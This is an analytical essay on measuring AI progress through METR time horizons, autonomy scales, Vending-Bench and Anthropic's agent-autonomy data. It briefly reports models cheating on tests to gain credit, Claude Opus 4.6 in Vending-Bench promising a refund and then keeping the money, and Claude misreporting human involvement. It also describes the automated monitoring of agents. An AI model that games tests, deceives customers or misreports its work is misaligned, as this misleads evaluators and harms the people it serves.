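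METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. Some tasks are quick for people but hard for AI, and adding several that take people a few minutes would lower GPT-4's estimated horizon but barely change GPT-5's. Revising the human times can also change the estimates. If METR decides that a task takes people eight hours instead of four, a model that completes it will get a longer horizon for the same work.

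The difference is large enough to affect plans. The frontier horizon grows 4.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 165 days, and 6.9-fold if it doubles every 131 days. After a year, a two-hour horizon would become about nine hours at the slower rate and 14 at the faster one. METR considers the revised suite better overall, but both doubling times are valid measurements of slightly different sets of work.

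The choice of starting date affects the estimated doubling time at least as much. On the revised suite, the doubling time is 89 days for models released since 2024 and 196 days for models released since 2019. The original suite also gave 196 days since 2019 after METR added the 2025 models. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

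### Longer tasks in November 2026

The long tasks METR had added were soon too few to measure the newest models reliably. In early March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its analysis, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That was more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months before Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), who had recently joined METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she didn't take the figure literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning to its public chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

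Measuring a strong system's horizon requires a suite with enough hard tasks. Fitting the curve takes failures as well as successes, and if a system completes almost every task up to 16 hours long, its 50% point lies beyond the data. A horizon of 20 hours and one of 60 could then fit the results almost equally well.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones that call for judgement, where AI is weaker. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can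 complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

| Version | Tasks | Leading estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, 2025 | 170, of which 14 take at least 8 hours | o3: 110 minutes | 207 days since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 228, of which 31 take at least 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.5: 5 hours 20 minutes | 131 days since 2023 |
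| November 2026 | Adds much longer and more open-ended tasks | GPT-6 Astra: about a working week | About 3.6 months |

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the January figures of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. This suggests that fast growth continued rather than sped up again. The leading estimates fit this. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 7.5-fold between Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which was available by September 2026. That is 2.9 doublings in about ten months, or one every three and a half months. The calculation is rough because the two estimates come from different suites.

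Newsroom America says the doubling time on METR's original chart was four months, but it was seven. Four months is much closer to the January 2026 figure for models since 2023. A reader who compared 3.6 months with the original seven would conclude that progress had nearly doubled in speed, but much of the difference comes from starting the trend at a later date.

The working-week figure also depends on people's guesses, since most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, according to Faisal. Timing three people on each of 50 week-long tasks instead would take 6,000 hours of skilled work, more than twice the total for the original study, even if everyone succeeded on the first attempt. If the estimators thought that long tasks took twice as long as they do, a true horizon of two and a half days would appear as a working week. An error that affects all the tasks equally has less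 effect on the doubling time. When ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, doubling times changed by less than 10%, though individual horizons changed much more.

New task suites also make old predictions difficult to score. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. A horizon of one working week would be near the top of her range. But she made the prediction before METR added the longer tasks, so some of the difference from 24 hours could come from the new suite. A scenario that specifies a time horizon for 2030 should therefore state the number of hours, the task suite and the success rate.

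## Testing whether a task-length estimate can be trusted

METR calculates a time horizon from how long the tasks take humans, a fitted curve, and a decision about which runs count as successes. An error in any of these can change the result by a factor of two or more. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, as it did in METR's January 2026 results for models since 2023, an estimate of twice the true value makes AI look about four months more advanced than it is, and an estimate of ten times the true value makes it look about 14 months more advanced.

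### Errors in the human times

Fithian notes that METR had no usable human completion time for 29% of its 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are scarcest for the long tasks, which matter most for recent models. In the suite that METR (2026) released in January, 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had only estimated times, compared with about a fifth of the shorter tasks. Where METR did time people, it typically had about four attempts per task, including failures.

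METR's calculation treats its figure for how long each task takes a human as exact. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with uncertainty in those figures included, and the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%. Random errors on different tasks partly cancel out, but errors in the same direction on every task do not. If METR's workers were all faster or all slower than typical professionals, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes would become about 2 hours 20 minutes or 12 hours 15 minutes.

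METR excludes failed attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are, because someone who gives up after ten hours would have needed longer than that to finish. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. However, METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires are new to the project. Both could be true, since the published horizons may be too short for a newcomer and too long for an experienced employee.

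Doubling times are much more reliable, and changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check it. If it made the long tasks look half as long as they would be for an average professional, while the times for short tasks were correct, Opus 4.5's true horizon would be twice the published figure and GPT-4's would be unchanged. The average doubling time between the two models would then fall from 4.9 months to 4.3.

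The doubling time also depends on which tasks the researchers choose. Kwa and colleagues tried their method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with estimates of how long each would take a human, and got a doubling time of less than three months. ErnestScribbler's result shows that the trend on METR's own suite is robust to errors in timing, but it doesn't establish a robust trend in AI capability.

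### Whether all doublings are equal

Using results from 26 systems, Fithian found that tasks get barely more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time, as METR assumes in fitting its curve.

If task difficulty doesn't rise evenly with each doubling of human time, equal improvements in capability can produce very different gains in time horizon. Suppose difficulty rises by one point with every doubling, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only half a point in total. A system with a two-minute horizon that improves by half a point will reach 30 minutes, which is almost four doublings. A system with a 30-minute horizon that improves by the same amount will reach only 42 minutes.

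The number of doublings probably overstates the progress of 2023 and 2024. On the revised suite, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two years later. About three of the four doublings between them fell in the easy range. The later doublings, from one hour to five hours and beyond, were harder.

The flat range also makes horizons within it imprecise, because a small change in a system's results changes its horizon a lot. Fithian's estimates for some systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. This sensitivity may help explain why the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57% when METR changed its tasks. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the flat range is not a reason to distrust recent horizons.

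Fithian doesn't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. The paper also gave each system an ability score without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore record relative ability well even where the minutes on its axis are wrong.

Forecasts are more vulnerable to this problem because nobody knows whether difficulty rises steadily for tasks longer than those in the suite. If difficulty again barely rose between week-long and month-long tasks, horizons would grow quickly with little improvement in AI, while a steep rise would slow their growth. Someone who extends the trend line to month-long tasks assumes that difficulty does neither.

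In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) had already acknowledged that a more flexible curve would be better, and said it had kept the simple one partly because it was easy to understand. According to Fithian, METR later tried flexible curves and found that they predicted no better, probably because it had fitted a separate one to each system. Fithian used one shared curve, which did predict results on unseen tasks better.

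Having too few tasks of some lengths can also distort the fit. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The original suite had only about six tasks of two to four hours. Most were cybersecurity contests, and the model failed all of them, which pulled down the curve for shorter tasks too. A reader can catch this problem by comparing the curve with the actual success rate in each range of lengths.

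The same check is useful for the trend over time. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four models of progress to the January 2026 data. They fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR replies on its website that an exponential trend fits the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR also sees no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped curve would require. Its case for exponential growth so far is strong. But several curves that look exponential today could diverge by 2030, and Moss's result is a good reason to write scenarios for more than one of them.

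### Models near the top of the suite

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If task length doubles every 131 days, those limits are almost 16 months of progress apart. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

Adding more short tasks wouldn't narrow the interval. Opus 4.6 already succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, so its results there barely help determine whether its horizon is 10 hours or 50. Its results on individual long tasks are more informative. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra was therefore willing to revise her forecast upwards despite the noise.

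On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned readers about measurements above 16 hours. For a model in that range, a planner can use the lower bound of the confidence interval as a cautious minimum, but should give little weight to the central estimate and the upper bound. A difference between the central estimates of two such models may be noise.

Models missing from a chart can also mislead readers. In August 2026, METR's chart still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR says it has limited capacity and publishes a result only when it has an estimate it can stand behind. A flat stretch at the end of the chart may therefore reflect unmeasured new models rather than slower progress.

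Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November 2026 update. The longer tasks they added should extend the range in which METR can tell strong models apart. But most of the new human completion times are estimates, which adds uncertainty about what an hour on the scale means.

### How to count cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same scaffold. Cheating here means gaining credit by breaking the rules of the test or exploiting a fault in it. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

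| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The top and bottom estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, which is about 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

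METR's standard method is to count these runs as failures. That makes sense for an employer, who has no use for work that only appears to be finished. It is less suitable for measuring what the model can do, because cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model could have done it honestly. The first row assumes that the model would always have failed without cheating, and the last assumes that it would always have succeeded. If METR caught all the cheating, the true figure should lie between them. Any cheating it missed would count as success and make even the first figure too high.

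METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. That conclusion is reasonable, but because it relies on the trend, it would be circular to then count GPT-5.6 Sol as new evidence for the trend.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR published it. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

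METR also believes that the wording of the instructions and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so changing either could change the measured horizon even if the model's ability stayed the same. Testers should publish the cheating rate and the horizon under each way of scoring cheating, as METR did here. Readers can then ignore the issue if the horizons are close, and avoid relying on either if they are as far apart as 11 and 270 hours.

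### Other kinds of work

METR expects time horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, even though it has found similar exponential growth in the domains it has studied. If the range were a factor of 1,000, the same system could have a horizon of one minute on some work and about 17 hours on other work. A hospital manager therefore can't use a horizon measured on software tasks to work out the system's horizon on medical records.

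Before applying the method to another kind of work, a researcher has to check that AI does worse on tasks that take people longer. According to Fithian, METR found that this relationship was weak for questions about videos and doubted that the metric was sound there. Fithian also cites a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of work tasks. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index gave a similar result.

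Where task length only weakly predicts success, a time horizon becomes very unstable. In the earlier example of a two-hour horizon, METR's curve had a slope of 0.6. A system that improved from 50% to 55% on two-hour tasks would raise its horizon by about a quarter. If the slope were 0.1, the same five-point improvement would quadruple the horizon, which would look dramatic on a chart even though a customer would hardly notice the difference. For such work, a plain success rate is less misleading.

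Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that many of these tasks are so unrealistic that readers risk overinterpreting even the 80% horizons. It relies partly on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, which includes the automatic scoring and the absence of other people or AI systems. METR agrees that its tasks are less messy than most paid work and reports that AI did worse on the messier ones.

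The doubling time for task length measured on software could be too short for other work, such as management consulting, if AI is improving faster on work that is easy to check. Developers can train a model on such work by automatically rewarding correct answers, which is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on other work may not have accelerated as much.

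METR's November 2026 update included tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results are relevant to automating AI research, because a system that can write the code for an experiment may still be poor at deciding which experiment is worth running. Neither result measures the gap in hours. It would also help to know how often METR's researchers find a colleague's design useful, because the models' failure means less if most human proposals fail too.

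Figures from inside the AI companies suggest a much larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. For models Naam matched as closely as he could, the extrapolated 80% horizon was 33 times the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times Google's. His estimate for the whole frontier on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

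The comparison supports caution about real work, but the title overstates the case. Naam derived the longer horizons from an index of many benchmarks, so they are not METR measurements, and 26.7 hours is well above the point at which METR considered its suite unreliable. He also discusses the objection that some requests in the companies' data may have been impossible, which could considerably affect the 80% horizon. With a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 24 minutes. If 15% of requests were impossible at any length, the system would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would fall to about five minutes.

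Familiarity with the work could explain another part of the gap, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own maintainers. If the companies' figures reflect how long their own experienced staff would take, they will be much shorter than METR's for that reason alone. Together, these two differences could make the figures differ by a factor of 25 or more even if neither set of data contains an error. An employer should still plan around the shorter figures, because its requests will resemble OpenAI's everyday work more than METR's test suite.

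### Estimating the horizon at 99% success

For many uses, a 50% success rate is far too low. METR (2026) gives a formula for converting the 50% horizon into one for any other success rate, p. For a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, it becomes

t = 120 × ((1 − p)/p)^1.155

where t is in minutes. At 99%, t is 0.6 minutes. But METR chose this curve because it was convenient and fitted the data reasonably well, and few of its results are close to 99%.

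The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a different curve in 2025. He assumed that a system has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then halves with every additional stretch of a fixed length, in the same way that a radioactive material decays with a fixed half-life:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

Here h is the 50% horizon. The two curves agree at two hours but give different answers elsewhere:

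| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 99% | 1.7 minutes | 0.6 minutes |

At a 99% success rate, the choice of curve changes the horizon by a factor of almost three. Ord's model predicts higher success rates than METR's curve on short tasks and much lower ones on long tasks. For a task that takes a person 16 hours, Ord's model predicts a 0.4% success rate, while METR's curve predicts 14%.

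*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the two kinds of curve on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Both kinds produced similar rankings of the AI systems and horizons of similar size. This agreement is some reason to trust the 50% horizon, but it is little evidence about horizons at very high or very low success rates.

METR's repeated runs provide some evidence against a single constant failure rate. Fithian calculated that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs on a task would be all successes or all failures if every run were independent and METR's curve were correct. The actual figure was 83%, so some tasks are evidently much harder for AI systems than others of the same length.

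Ord's idea is consistent with this if the failure rate varies between tasks. Suppose a system has a half-life of 40 minutes on half of the tasks and 10.4 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is still 50% at two hours. It is 88% at 15 minutes and 29% at eight hours, fairly close to the 86% and 23% on METR's curve. The 99% horizon is 1.1 minutes, between the two figures in the table. Random mistakes during a task and differences between tasks could therefore both affect how success rates fall with task length.

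Even the published 80% horizons are less reliable than they look. METR warns that it doesn't estimate them independently, because the curve it fits has only two adjustable numbers. Suppose a system improves at very long tasks, and the new fit has a 50% horizon of 150 minutes instead of 120 and a slope of 0.5 instead of 0.6. Its 80% horizon then falls from 24 to 22 minutes, even though the system is no worse at short tasks. Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

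METR expects time horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% horizon, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. That may be right, but both trends come from the same fitted curves, so their similarity is limited evidence about how the 99% horizon will grow.

A user who needs 99% reliability should test for it directly. If a system completes 300 different tasks drawn at random from the work it will do, without failing any, the user can be about 95% confident that its success rate is at least 99%. Running the same task 300 times wouldn't show this, because the system might still fail on other tasks. Finding 300 suitable tasks is impractical for eight-hour software projects but easy for an accounts office with a year's worth of invoices.

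## Measuring autonomy and long-range planning

A time horizon measures what a system can do once somebody has prepared the work for it. In an ordinary job, someone also has to explain what they want, answer questions, approve risky steps and notice when things go wrong. Members of the OECD's expert group suggested autonomy or long-range planning as the third axis of capability, but a planner who adopts this has to decide which kind of autonomy to measure.

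### Ability, permission and practice

Autonomy can refer to what a system is able to do alone, what it is allowed to do alone, or what it is observed doing alone. For example, a system moving a bank's database could work alone for four days but might need a manager's approval every hour. To measure the ability, autonomy must be defined more exactly, as how little help a system needs to reach a stated standard of work.

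If the bank instead required approval once a day, the permission would change immediately but the ability would stay the same. The logs might not change either if staff kept intervening out of habit.

The Government Office for Science separates ability from permission in its 2026 scenarios. At the low end of its capability axis, systems struggle with longer, open-ended tasks. Its adoption axis runs from people placing significant constraints on AI's autonomy to granting it significant access and autonomy. In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. People stay involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth for social, legal and practical reasons, including a shortage of computing power. In Transformation Economy, people are no longer involved in most tasks, and many lose their jobs. A single autonomy axis would have given these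 two scenarios different scores, and readers might have concluded that one had better AI.

Logs alone can't show whether ability or permission limits a system's autonomy. In the office's Slow Burn scenario, AI still sometimes needs people to intervene, and people also restrict what it may do. Both would appear in the logs as human involvement. A government that wanted faster adoption would need to know which mattered more, because new liability rules won't help much if the systems keep making mistakes.

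### Two scales of autonomy

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a 2026 scheme for rating the risks of AI agents, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea equipment. Carmakers and regulators use a similar scale for self-driving cars.

Morris and colleagues name each level of their AI scale after the AI's role. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name each level after the role of the user, who may be a person or another AI agent.

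| Level | Role of the AI (Morris and colleagues) | Role of the user (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI: a person does everything | Not used |
| 1 | Tool: automates routine sub-tasks under full human control | Operator: plans and directs the work, with help on request |
| 2 | Consultant: does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
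| 3 | Collaborator: coordinates goals and tasks with a person as an equal | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Expert: leads, while a person gives feedback or does sub-tasks | Approver: steps in only to approve risky actions or remove obstacles |
| 5 | Agent: works fully autonomously | Observer: can read the logs and use an emergency off switch |

The two scales are easy to confuse. A "consultant" system has little autonomy if the AI is the consultant, but a good deal if the user is. The scales also differ at the top level, where Morris and colleagues expect a fully autonomous AI to know when to consult people, while Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent has no way to receive advice. A regulation that refers to "level 5 autonomy" should therefore say which scale it means.

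Feng and colleagues illustrate their scale with a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. The request, model, tools and computer are the same at every level. At level 1, the user decides what to search for, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises documents. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan that the user can edit, and asks whether to skip an article it can't open because of a paywall. At level 3, the agent writes and carries out the plan itself but asks the user which research to explore further. At level 4, it chooses the datasets and a format for the report, then asks the user to confirm the format. At level 5, it delivers a finished report without asking the user anything.

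### Capability or design choice?

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. Their example supports this, since the same agent can work at any of the five levels. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple program that does calculations in the background all day has a lot. Morris and colleagues similarly point out that even when a car can drive itself anywhere, people may turn the system off to teach a learner, take a driving test or enjoy the drive.

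One reason to treat autonomy as a capability is that permission can't supply a missing ability. If an agent keeps repeating a failed search, removing its supervisor only lets it waste more money. Permissions can also change much faster than abilities. A company can drop an approval requirement in an afternoon, so anyone planning for 2030 needs to know what the agent would do without it. Feng and colleagues note that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind use the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously as a risk threshold.

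Morris and colleagues take a position between these two, arguing that capability limits the levels of autonomy people can choose from. They estimate that a competent narrow system is probably enough for AI as a tool, while full autonomy probably requires a general system at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. These estimates are judgements, and the required level surely varies with the task, since sending meeting reminders unsupervised takes far less ability than running a clinical trial.

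Feng and colleagues also give an example of how design levels can mislead. Suppose one agent can earn money entirely by itself, and another needs a user to click "approve" once. A safety test that counts only unaided success would treat the second agent as much less dangerous, although the risks are nearly the same. The useful quantity for a capability axis is how much help a system needs. Permission belongs with adoption, where a planner can record it without settling what "autonomy" ought to mean.

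Feng and colleagues propose a way to measure the help, which they call an assisted evaluation:

1. The tester chooses a required success rate and runs the agent without help. If it succeeds often enough, it is at level 5.
2. If it fails, the tester runs it again with a user who can approve or reject actions, as at level 4.
3. The user becomes more involved in each further round until the agent reaches the required rate. The type of help it needed determines its level.

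Suppose an agent completes 55 of 100 tasks alone, 72 with approvals and 84 when it can also ask for advice. It is at level 3 if the required success rate is 80%, but at level 4 if the rate is 70%. An autonomy level therefore needs a stated standard of performance, just as a breadth figure does.

The result also depends on the helper, because an expert who answers a question in detail may do the hardest part of the task. Testers should report who helped and for how long. The method also doesn't fully separate ability from design, because an agent programmed to wait for approval will fail the unaided round even if it could have done the work. Running that round with the approval requirement switched off would show whether ability or design caused the failure.

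### Why a long time horizon isn't enough

A system can have a long time horizon and still depend on people to direct it. METR's tasks come fully specified. One eight-hour task, for example, is to speed up software that tests trading strategies. The test doesn't measure the work that would come first in a bank, where somebody would have to discover that speed was the problem, decide how much improvement was worth paying for and get permission to change the program.

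The Government Office for Science warns that METR's time horizons don't imply equal autonomy in real-world domains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) illustrates this gap between task length and autonomy. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

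AI agents also often act with high autonomy on short tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to rate the autonomy of nearly a million actions by AI agents on a scale from 1 to 10. Automated checks on whether computer systems were working scored 8.0 on average, among the highest, and sending meeting reminders scored 7.6. A person could do either in minutes. High autonomy in practice and a long time horizon are therefore poor evidence of each other.

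### The parts of long-range planning

An agent given only a broad goal has to break it into steps and track which ones it has finished. It also has to recover from its mistakes, revise the plan when circumstances change and recognise when it needs to ask someone. A system can be good at some of these and bad at others, so a single pass or fail gives a developer little idea of what to fix.

Breaking down a goal is probably the easiest part to test separately. A tester can give an agent the request for a report on generative AI and ask experts to judge its plan before any work begins. But the agent may not follow its plan, even if the plan is good. Testing the other parts requires a task long enough for things to go wrong.

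In Vending-Bench, a test that the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. Each step is easy, but a full run involves reading and writing more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with cash and stock worth about $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. The worst of its five runs ended with $476, less than it had started with. Agents typically failed because they lost track of the business. Some assumed that orders had arrived when they hadn't, and never recovered. One tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The failures had no clear connection to when a model ran out of room for earlier messages,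 so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported an average final balance of about $8,018 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $5,478 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Developers have since released far stronger models, so the gap may be much smaller now.

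The final balance is easy to compare, but it doesn't show which part of planning improved. It can also reward bad conduct. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, raised its score by promising a customer a refund and then deciding to keep the money. A real shop owner might well prefer an agent that earned less and paid its refunds. The test is also a poor measure of whether an agent knows when to ask for guidance, because the agent has no owner to consult.

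Kwa and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with o1 suggested that models were getting better at recovering from errors. Anthropic has tested something close to revising a plan by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If matching means making the same choice, the test couldn't show Claude outperforming the researcher, because it would count a better idea as a failure. Comparing how the two choices turned out would be more informative.

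Knowing when to ask for help is the hardest part to score, because an agent can ask too little or too much. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 tasks lack a vital detail, and the agent stops to ask on 30 tasks, including 15 of those 20. It has caught 75% of the cases where it needed help, but half of its questions were unnecessary. An agent that never asked would look more autonomous in the logs but would have to guess on all 20. Morris and colleagues treat knowing when to ask as an ability that the higher levels of autonomy may require.

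In Anthropic's data, its programming agent Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. In a sample of 500,000 completed stretches of work, 35% of the stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 12% to request passwords or other access, and 11% to get approval. An agent that asks for a password hasn't necessarily planned badly, so a simple count of questions combines stops caused by limited ability with stops caused by limited permissions.

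### Autonomy in everyday use

Anthropic's study is the most detailed public account of how much independence people allow an agent. It mainly measures turn duration, the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

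The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. If ability alone determined how long the agent worked, new models would probably have caused jumps, so this somewhat supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy can change separately from capability. Users may have learned to trust the agent, given it more ambitious projects or benefited from improvements to the software around it.

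But turn duration is a weak measure by itself. One version of Claude Opus 4.6 writes 2.5 times as fast as the regular one. If writing speed were the only limit, a 45-minute turn would take 18 minutes with the faster version, even though the agent did the same work just as independently. The mix of users also affects turn duration. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and one possible reason is that the number of users doubled in about a month.

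METR's five-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 measures human working time, while the 45-minute turn duration measures elapsed time, so subtracting one from the other does not show how much ability goes unused. Anthropic acknowledges this difference but still concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The smooth trend makes that conclusion plausible, but the short median turn is weak evidence for it because many requests are small.

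Other measures can seem to contradict one another. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions' experience did so in over 40%, which suggests that experienced users allowed more autonomy. But they also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, which suggests that they allowed less. Anthropic's explanation, which seems right, is that experienced users had stopped checking every action and instead watched for problems. A law that required approval for every action would force them to work like beginners again without necessarily making anyone safer.

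Anthropic also counted how often its own staff intervened. From August to December 2025, the average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that staff were not intervening less out of carelessness, which would probably have made the results worse.

Across Anthropic's wider business, where customers build their own agents, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. The true figure is probably lower, because Claude classified the actions, and researchers who checked its work found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But a customer may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the results fairly easily. Trust may grow more slowly in medicine or law.

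### Delegated work inside AI companies

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that the company will publish such measures regularly.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal AI R&D. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", AI does most of a task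 from a high-level request and people only supervise. None of the work reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change, because the measure counts only work above a threshold. For example, if "leads" began at half of a task and AI's share of every task rose from 45% to 55%, the measure would go from 0% to 100% although the division of labour had hardly changed. The full distribution across levels would be more useful to a forecaster than the 26% alone.

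The 26% estimate is too low if Claude again identifies human involvement where there is none, as it did in the earlier study. If researchers settle the important questions in conversations that leave no record, Claude will miss their contribution and the estimate will be too high.

"Supervise" also needs explaining at this scale. According to IT之家, one automatic system checked over a billion decisions by agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. Software therefore does most of the routine supervision, which a count of human interventions would not include.

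In October, Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development. AI is taking over some components of the work, but people remain involved. This is compatible with a figure like Anthropic's 26%, because AI can lead many tasks without speeding up the whole process much if the remaining tasks determine how long it takes. The two findings can't show whose AI is more autonomous, because Anthropic estimated who leads the work and Google judged how fast it goes.

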